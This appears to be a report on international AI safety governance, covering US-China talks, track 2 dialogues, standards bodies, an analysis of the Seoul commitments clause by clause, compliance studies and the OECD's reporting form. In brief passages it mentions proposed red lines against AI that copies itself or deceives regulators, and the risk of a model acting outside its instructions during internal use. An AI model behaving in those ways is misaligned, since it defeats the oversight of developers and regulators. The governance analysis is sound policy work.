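*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that talks can cause capability leakage and can also reveal how capable a country's or company's models already are. Just describing where a company spends its research money can reveal this. Even discussing safety research can cause capability leakage. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it both easier to control and more useful, and research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

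Their list of lower-risk topics includes lessons from risk assessments and outside audits, "red lines" that no developer should cross, possible routes to a catastrophe, and methods for detecting abnormal model behavior. A company could discuss most of these using material it has already published.

A subject can be safe to discuss and still produce no agreement if the two sides see it differently. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, reading each in its original language. They marked 430 passages by the risk or type of rule discussed, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was strong on unreliable systems, telling users how a system works, using AI to improve safety, and bringing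 different groups together. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model testing and outside audits.

The overlap was weak on risk assessments and information disclosure, two of the main things developers are expected to do under international pledges. Even where the countries agree on a topic, they can mean different things by it. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also covers gambling and pornography. The test in American documents was whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than the internet already does. An engineer who has run such tests can spot that mismatch faster than a diplomat can.

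Siddiqui and colleagues suggest which forum should handle each topic. Governments would take the testing of security-relevant capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would cover the reliability of commercial products and their resistance to attack, industry groups would cover the labelling of AI-generated content, and track 2 (unofficial) dialogues would cover newer ideas such as registering large models. These pairings are sensible, but the evidence for them is dated. The documents are from April 2024 or earlier, and the analysis of the American side relies heavily on an order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. The researchers also did not formally measure how consistently they coded the passages.

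*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risks of cooperation by four criteria: whether joint work would advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm | Verdict |
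|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: methods for checking claims about models and computers | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if the parties check only known facts | Possible, for instance during inspections | Possible, through hidden flaws in a shared tool | Less challenging |
| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | Unlikely | Minimal where knowledge is already shared | Avoidable with careful choice of topic | No direct route, but parties may tilt the text their way | Less challenging |
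| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, though perhaps marginal | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or tampering | More challenging |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Unlikely, except indirectly | Possible, through techniques that bring out full ability | High for cyber tests, low for bias tests | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests | More challenging |

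Bucknall and colleagues' favourable verdict on verification depends on what the partners do. Suppose American and Chinese researchers want to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The method probably wouldn't make any model more capable. But inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, and designing a device to monitor the chips could require detailed knowledge of them. A partner might also plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues raise these dangers and suggest developing the tools openly, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. That would help against sabotage but do little to limit what inspectors learn. Their verdict therefore holds for published research and open code, but looks doubtful for a trial inspection at a working data centre.

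Some harmless subjects look dangerous because they fall under the heading of evaluations. Two developers can compare how they calculate a margin of error, or how they choose human experts as a baseline, without revealing any test questions. A company should therefore approve specific topics for discussion rather than broad areas such as evaluations, which contain both safe and unsafe topics.

### The talks between the United States and China

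The US and Chinese governments have tried official talks on AI twice. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start them near San Francisco in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, 2024). Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024 the presidents still agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

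The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China until spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump also set limits, saying of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

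On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sharing a reporting format would be fairly safe, but such an exchange could also include techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, which would be risky to share.

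The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour and also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not take major military action autonomously. If both governments confirm this, it goes further than the nuclear agreement. The Chinese wording was more general. Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Early reports from Shenzhen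 mention no agreement on testing methods.

No frontier developer appears to have taken part in the AI talks. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the presidents' summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September, but Nvidia's main interest there was selling chips. Companies would matter more if the talks turned to practical measures. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system that requires major companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows.

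ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with one or two manageable subjects, as the US and Chinese governments did with nuclear weapons in 2024. That is good advice for companies too. A developer that sends its government a short note on one answerable question, such as how to describe a test result so that a foreign institute can interpret it, will probably be more useful than one that asks to join the talks.

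### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, counts 12 track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk. The best known is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum runs. Its members include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

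The group first met in 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in 2024, it proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval or deceive regulators. Guest and Williams note that some company figures signed the Beijing statement. At the third meeting, in Venice, participants identified methods for verifying claims about AI systems as an area for cooperation.

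It is hard to tell what these meetings have changed. Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, joined the Seoul safety pledges two months after the Beijing statement, but there is no evidence that the dialogue caused this. No large developer appears to have adopted the one-third target. Founders Pledge, which recommends funding the dialogues' former parent organisation, writes in *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy* that public arguments for such talks are "often extremely fuzzy" about how building trust leads to results. Some of the research also comes from people close to the dialogues. Fynn Heide, who wrote the advice to organisers with Guest and Aird, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, and two of Bucknall's co-authors worked there. These researchers know the meetings well but also have a reason to think them worthwhile.

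Other dialogues have more modest and tangible aims. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have been writing a glossary of military AI terms, starting with six terms, including "autonomy and automation", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Officials can use an agreed definition without accepting a political position, though the definition doesn't make anyone safer by itself.

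### Briefing the Security Council

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September 2026, in the week of the Washington summit, the Associated Press reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already spoken at the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. The Council can invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, but these guests cannot vote or take part in drafting resolutions.

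A Council briefing gives 15 governments, including China's and Russia's, the same account at the same time, so nobody can accuse the company of privately briefing one side. But the format leaves almost no time to examine a claim. A chief executive who tells the Council that AI could endanger everyone should therefore provide a written statement that separates test results from predictions, and name someone who will answer technical questions from any member. This proposed practice would take a company a few days' work, and it would give smaller delegations, which have no AI institute of their own, something to check.

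### Supplying evidence to scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. AISI houses the secretariat, which Britain has promised to maintain until it has a permanent international home, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Global Insights on AI Safety* (2025). Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the first version, along with the EU and the UN. The report summarises evidence without recommending policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) adds that scientists are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than politicians are.

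Companies can comment on drafts, but the chair and his independent writers decide what goes in. A developer's most valuable contribution is data that nobody else has, such as how often people try to misuse a model or how well a safeguard works in daily use. A number sent in a private email is of little use because readers can't check it. The company should instead publish a short technical note giving the method, the sample and the main weaknesses, and send it to the writers well before their deadline. The UN's scientific panel needs the same kind of material for its yearly report.

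Supplying evidence also gives a company influence, because it chooses which results to publish. If developers release studies of safeguards that worked and withhold the failures, even an honest reviewer will be too optimistic. Companies can reduce this problem by announcing a study before they know the result and publishing it either way. Medical researchers have long registered trials in advance for this reason. AI developers rarely do so, and the practice is only *proposed* here.

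### How a formal standard is made

A formal standard is a technical document that a recognised standards body adopts by vote. For AI, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee called SC 42. It works in stages:

1. A national standards body or another recognised participant proposes a subject. Member countries vote for about 12 weeks, and enough of them have to offer experts.
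2. A working group writes the draft. Many of its members are company engineers.
3. The committee's member countries comment until most of their objections have gone.
4. National bodies vote on the full draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the draft needs further technical changes, the members hold a final eight-week vote before publication.

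According to ISO, a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Each country has one vote, cast by its national body, such as the American National Standards Institute, Britain's BSI or the Standardization Administration of China. Companies have no vote, but they can join a national committee, help shape its position and nominate engineers to write the draft. A multinational can do this in several countries, so it may have more influence than one would expect from the voting rules.

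In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes standards to support the AI Act, and final votes take account of each country's population. If the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that companies following it meet the requirements it covers. In 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. No such standard yet exists for frontier models, which is why the EU's code of practice matters so much to their developers.

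A standard that names a particular test may be useless by the time it appears three years later, so formal standards work better for things that change slowly, such as vocabulary, record-keeping, incident categories and how to report uncertainty. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. Independent auditors can certify compliance, but the standard sets no threshold for dangerous abilities, so a certificate is weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

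Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies often use standards work to advance their own interests, though they think the main bodies still function well. Drafts can also change significantly. Siddiqui and colleagues found that in 2024 a Chinese national committee included the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a draft safety standard, then removed it from a later version. Such changes happen before the final vote, so a company that joins only for the vote will miss them.

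### The standards Britain promised before Miami

The standards that Downing Street promised from AISI do not appear to have come out by early December. Earlier announcements suggest what they might contain. In April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would use a July meeting of the AI institutes to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to develop "interoperable" standards for AI security and to pick priority areas for common international standards, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

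Whatever AISI publishes will probably be guidance at first, since no national standards bodies have voted on it. An institute can write and revise guidance in months, using what it has learned from testing real models. But a developer in California or Hangzhou has no duty to follow a British document, and other governments may see it as Britain's view. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the approach to Politico as almost a "coalition of the willing", enikos.gr reported. If several institutes adopted the same text and used it in their tests, developers would have a practical reason to follow it long before ISO finished a formal version.

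Developers should comment on such a draft in writing and say which requirements they already meet, which they could meet and by when, and which they think would not improve safety. General praise for "international alignment" does not help the drafters decide what to change.

### A brief for a delegation

Staff need written instructions before they travel. Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer with the virology test, accepts an invitation to a two-day track 1.5 meeting in Singapore with American, Chinese and European participants. Its brief, a *proposed* model, could fit on one page:

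> You attend as individuals who know how Northmere tests models, and you should give your own opinions. You may not commit the company or speak for any government. If someone asks for a commitment, offer to pass the request on. You may discuss how we decide that a model has reached a threshold, how we choose experts for comparison, how we report uncertainty, and what a common definition of a serious incident should include. Do not discuss, even at dinner, unreleased models or their scores, training methods, techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, test questions, unfixed flaws, or the security of our weights. Our lawyers have checked the slides, the topics you may discuss and the list of participants. Share no other documents. If a discussion turns to prices, customers or release dates, object and leave. Within two days, write down what you disclosed, what others asked for and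 what you agreed to follow up, but do not record who else said what.

The mandate protects the other participants as well as Northmere. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make clear how little influence each person may have over their employer, because trust suffers when a company later does something its engineer argued against. They also encourage socialising, so the warning about dinner matters, because people are less careful once the formal session ends.

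Besides export controls, the lawyers need to check sanctions, which can also apply to a conversation, and competition law, which applies when rival developers meet. American staff also need to know about the Logan Act of 1799, which bars private citizens from negotiating without permission with a foreign government over a dispute with the United States. No one has ever been convicted under it, but telling the State Department about the trip in advance makes the company's purpose harder to misread.

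Staff can keep the record without breaking the promise not to reveal who said what, provided they write down only their own disclosures and any requests, without naming who made them. If an engineer accidentally reveals an unreleased score over coffee, Northmere can find out from the record within two days and decide whom to warn.

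## Making public commitments that outsiders can check

Staff at an international meeting usually can't commit their company, but its leaders can, often in a public pledge. Outsiders learn little from a pledge unless they can later tell whether the company kept it. To make that possible, a pledge needs five things: a person inside the company responsible for carrying it out, a date, a measure of success, an outside checker, and a rule for changing it. This is a proposed test for reading existing pledges and writing better ones, and no government or standards body applies it.

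Public commitments are easier to check when they include a deadline. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Without a public deadline, it was hard to say whether the three had broken their promise or were just slow.

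### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The most detailed pledge to come out of the summits is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in Seoul in May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. They were 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States, bringing the total to 20.

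The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. Eight numbered clauses describe what they will do. The table follows the wording of AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments don't define compliance, so the third column is a proposal.

| Clause | What it asks | What would count as keeping it | What leaves a way out |
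|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | A dated assessment for every frontier model | Tests before and during training are only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and monitor how close models come | Published thresholds with examples, and a record of each check | The company chooses its own thresholds |
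| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | A list of safeguards for each threshold | The company only has to "articulate" its approach |
| IV | Set out what happens at a threshold, and do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below it | A written procedure, and a halt if the case arises | "In the extreme"; the company judges the remaining risk |
| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Yearly figures for staff or spending | No minimum amount |
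| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | A named officer with a budget | "Sufficient" resources |
| VII | Tell the public how the work is going, and give trusted actors more detail | Regular reports, and a list of who received the rest | An exception for sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help assess risks and compliance | A statement of who took part and what they saw | "How, if at all" |

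The promise in clause IV to halt a model would burden a company the most, but its effect depends on thresholds that the company sets for itself under clause II. A developer can avoid ever halting by setting these thresholds high. The clause also says they should align with relevant international agreements. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris meeting, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China was not among them. No agreed set of thresholds has followed, so each company still uses its own.

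Clause VIII is weaker than it looks. A company that lets no outsider near its models can keep the promise by saying so.

The definition of "frontier AI" covers models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a signatory that has fallen behind its competitors can also argue that its current models are exempt. The text also gives preference to "home governments", meaning those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Under clause VII, an American developer could give its confidential results to the US government but not to the South Korean or British governments, and still say it had kept its word.

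The commitments allow companies to alter their approach if they explain the change and their reasons in public updates. *Silent Revision* found gaps in developers' accounts of their own changes, which suggests that they often neglect this requirement.

Of the test's five parts, the Seoul text includes a date for the first framework and a rule for changes. Companies commit to assigning responsibility but don't have to name anyone. They choose their own measures, and no one has the job of checking.

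### What the compliance studies found

Volunteers and academics have checked compliance instead. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, a civil-society website, compared what the 16 original signatories had published with what they had promised. After the February 2025 deadline, it judged that six had met the pledges in full, four had done so in part and six had fallen short. xAI, for example, published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline, and published one in August.

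The tracker shows whether a company's documents match its promises, which is easier to establish than whether its staff follow them. It also reveals little about how good those documents are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study that gave Google DeepMind half marks for its promise to inform governments, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. The tracker's results and the study's are consistent, because a company can do everything the Seoul text requires and still manage risk poorly by the standards of older industries.

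In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from a group of seven AI companies and then from a second group of eight. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies against a rubric based on the commitments, using their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The first group averaged 69% and the second 44.6%.

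The first group of signatories contained most of the leading developers, which have more staff to write reports and face more public scrutiny. The second included firms such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, whose main business is not training frontier models, so some of the promises fitted them badly. Given these differences, the early signatories are not necessarily more honest.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, and companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret. A zero may mean that a company guards its weights poorly or that it sensibly disclosed nothing. Readers can't tell which from a public scorecard, so a promise about security needs a checker who can inspect the company's protections and publish a short verdict.

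The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a C+ overall or above a D for "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling systems more capable than people. The index grades overall safety practice and only partly measures whether companies keep their promises. The December edition came out before the policy changes and new pledges of 2026.

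All these studies rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so their results reflect how well companies report as well as how well they behave. Still, they all find that performance varies widely between companies that made the same promise, so a signature alone is a poor guide to how a company will behave.

### When a promise becomes expensive

Until 2026, the best-known promise to stop was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed the company to pausing the development of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The policy was an early model for the safety frameworks that the Seoul text later asked for. A rewritten policy without the promise to pause took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions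 to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned improvements to safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), arguing that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. If only the most careful developer pauses, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might not be able to implement the old policy's strongest safeguards alone.

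Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told Time that without clear trigger points, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Another objection is that Anthropic's promise to pause no longer applies when the race is close. That is when such a promise matters most, because a company far ahead of its competitors loses little by pausing. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

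Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would do little to slow the others. But it already had competitors in 2023, and its original promise was valuable partly because it did not depend on what they did. The change is hard to reconcile with clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which makes no exception for competition. Anthropic followed the Seoul rule for changing course by announcing the change and giving its reasons, but it gave up much of the commitment in clause IV. Other signatories had already made similar changes. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

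Critics could identify what Anthropic had dropped because the old promise was specific. A developer that had only promised to "act responsibly" could have made the same decision without changing the text of its policy.

California's frontier AI law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. This makes the main Seoul promise a legal duty for those companies, with a penalty for breaking it. But they still choose most of what goes in the framework, and being legally bound by it gives them a reason to promise less.

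### The pledges of 2026

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced much milder company pledges than the Seoul summit did. Indian and foreign developers agreed to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Outsiders can check the first promise fairly easily by seeing whether the findings are published. Both pledges could help countries that had little say in earlier summits, but neither would make a company hold back a dangerous model.

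The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to a checkable commitment. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee and meetings between the companies. The committee could be responsible for keeping the commitments, and the auditor could check that the companies keep them. Most pledges provide for neither role. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The public and other governments will learn very little from an audit if the company picks the auditor and only the White House reads the findings.

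A separate American arrangement has a more basic problem, which is that outsiders can't check a company against a text they haven't seen. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier models, but three months later the government had still not released it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. There may be good reasons to keep the results of a review secret, but they rarely apply to the rules.

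The Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, are public, but press reports disagree about how far companies committed to them. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reported that leading firms "have agreed on" the principles, and Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) calls the companies "signatories". Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that no company formally signed them.

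The Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, names no signatories. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies at the launch among those who helped to shape the text. In the same announcement, George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with national governments, says "we welcome" the principles. *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) reports that the King's Foundation, the charity that hosted the first meeting, also only thanks those who contributed. It is therefore accurate to say that these companies helped develop the text and that at least OpenAI publicly welcomed it. According to Freedom Bunker, royal sources told the Press Association that taking part and attending the reception showed voluntary support. Such support is much weaker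 than signing, because a company can attend a reception without its board approving anything.

Some of the text under the ten headings is more specific than the headings. For example, Thesis9 relays Politico's account that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI played a part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education and security. An outsider could check that by trying to appeal, although the hospital or court using the model would often be responsible. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) relays The Guardian's report that, under the principles, absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement. A company can endorse that statement and wait for governments to act.

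Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defended the principles for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about human values. By that standard, it would be unfair to fault the principles for lacking deadlines. Thesis9 makes the more practical argument that campaigners and journalists can quote the principles back at a company that acts against them. That works for the right to a human appeal, where the contradiction would be obvious, but it works badly for the second principle, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", because almost any company can call almost any decision prudent.

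### Turning "prudence at the frontier" into a promise

Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer whose model reached its biology threshold, wants to show that it takes the second principle seriously. It could publish this *proposed* pledge:

> From 1 March 2027, we will test every new frontier model for biological risk before release. A model reaches our biology threshold if, without safeguards, it scores higher than the average of at least twelve virologists on our private test. We will not release such a model until outside testers have made 1,000 attempts to get hazardous help from it and our safeguards have stopped at least 995. Our chief safety officer, Dr Anna Reyes, is responsible for this pledge and can block a release. An AI safety institute, or an evaluator with no financial stake in Northmere beyond its fee, will check the results and, on release day, publish a one-page statement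 on whether we met the pledge. We may remove hazardous details from the statement but may not change its conclusion. We will give 60 days' public notice of any change to this pledge, showing the old and new wording side by side with our reasons. A change will not apply to a model we have already begun to test.

Anyone can now check whether Northmere kept its main promise without seeing the dangerous test questions. If Northmere releases a model in June and no statement appears that day, it has broken the promise. The statement gives a verdict and a success rate for the safeguards, but Northmere and its evaluator keep the test questions and the successful attempts to bypass the safeguards private.

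The number of attempts matters as much as the pass mark. In its earlier test, Northmere saw no failures in 200 attempts after repairing its filter. When a tester sees no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 200 attempts, that is 1.5%. Five failures in 1,000 attempts give an upper limit of about 1%. Even these figures are too optimistic if real attackers are more skilled or persistent than the testers, so the evaluator should also say who made the attempts and how long they had.

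Northmere could cheat by swapping its private test for an easier one. To prevent this, it can give the evaluator the questions and marking guide before testing begins, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if even one word is changed. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the questions, but the evaluator can later use it to confirm that Northmere used the original test.

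An institute has no duty to check and may be too busy to do so. Northmere should therefore arrange a second evaluator before it publishes the pledge. Otherwise, if the institute is unavailable, Northmere will have to delay its model or break the pledge.

The rule on changes will be the hardest part of the pledge to keep. If a competitor releases a similar model without such safeguards, Northmere's managers will want to drop the pledge at once, for the same reasons Anthropic gave. The 60 days give customers, governments and staff time to object before a change takes effect. Exempting models already in testing from changes stops Northmere from weakening the pledge just because one of them is about to fail. If its leaders know they would not wait 60 days, they should write a shorter period or an explicit exception for competition into the pledge now. The promise would be weaker, but outsiders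 could judge its worth before relying on it.

The pledge covers only biological risk and public release. Northmere could still use a dangerous model internally for months, during which someone might steal the weights or the model might act outside its instructions. A promise about internal use would need its own measure and a checker who has access to the company long before any release.

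## Reporting to shared international templates

Companies write their pledges in their own words, which makes the pledges hard to compare. Standing reports are meant to solve this by having every company answer the same questions at regular intervals. An international body or a regulator publishes the answers or keeps them on file, and readers can compare each company with its rivals and with its own report from a year earlier. The OECD runs a voluntary public scheme for the G7, and the EU has a largely confidential one tied to its AI Act. California requires public reports, and New York will from January 2027.

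### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7's code of conduct lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire in which organisations explain how they carry out these actions. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk assessment, risk management and security, public documentation, internal governance, labelling of AI-made content, safety research, and the wider benefits of AI. Most questions were open-ended. For example, the first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* was how the organisation defines or classifies AI risks. The OECD estimated in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the form would take about three to four hours to complete.

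An organisation can file only if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups, so Chinese developers cannot file. Developers in the United Arab Emirates cannot file either, although their government supports the Hiroshima process and two of them signed the Seoul commitments.

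According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. Organisations must file at least once a year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD can remove a company from its listing for giving inaccurate information or acting against what it reported, but nobody at the OECD is responsible for finding out whether a company has done so.

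### What the first round produced

The OECD received 25 reports in 2025. The first 19 came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Japanese telecoms companies, small consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. The OECD (2025) concluded that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but it based this on what the organisations wrote about themselves in the early reports.

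The most thorough outside study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit. They read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of the framework's designers, developers and critics. They received 110 survey responses, mostly open-ended, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. Because the team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, the survey is a good source of complaints and ideas but can't show how common any view is.

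The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. Because the reports describe different things at different levels of detail, readers can't use them to tell whether OpenAI tests its models more thoroughly than Google.

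Some of the largest developers gave the least direct answers. About a third of all the reports relied heavily on links, and Bogen and colleagues found that some companies used links instead of answering. For example, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins its first answer by referring to the company's Preparedness Framework. Linking saves a company from writing the same thing twice, but if the linked page changes, readers can't tell what the company claimed when it filed.

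The reports also contained few numbers. Companies described deliberate attempts to break their models but rarely gave an error rate or test score, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Bogen and colleagues blame the form for part of this, because in many questions companies were asked whether they had a certain practice but not what it was.

The clearest benefit was internal. Filers said the process helped them spot gaps, assign responsibilities and gather scattered policies in one place. That is believable, especially for smaller firms, but the only evidence is the filers' own accounts. Bogen and colleagues disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings and that one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon Web Services. They still criticize the big developers' answers, which suggests that these ties did not soften their conclusions.

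### The revision of 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the form in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and the form marks which of these groups each question is for. Many open questions are now checkbox lists with room for an explanation. These changes address two of the main complaints about the first round.

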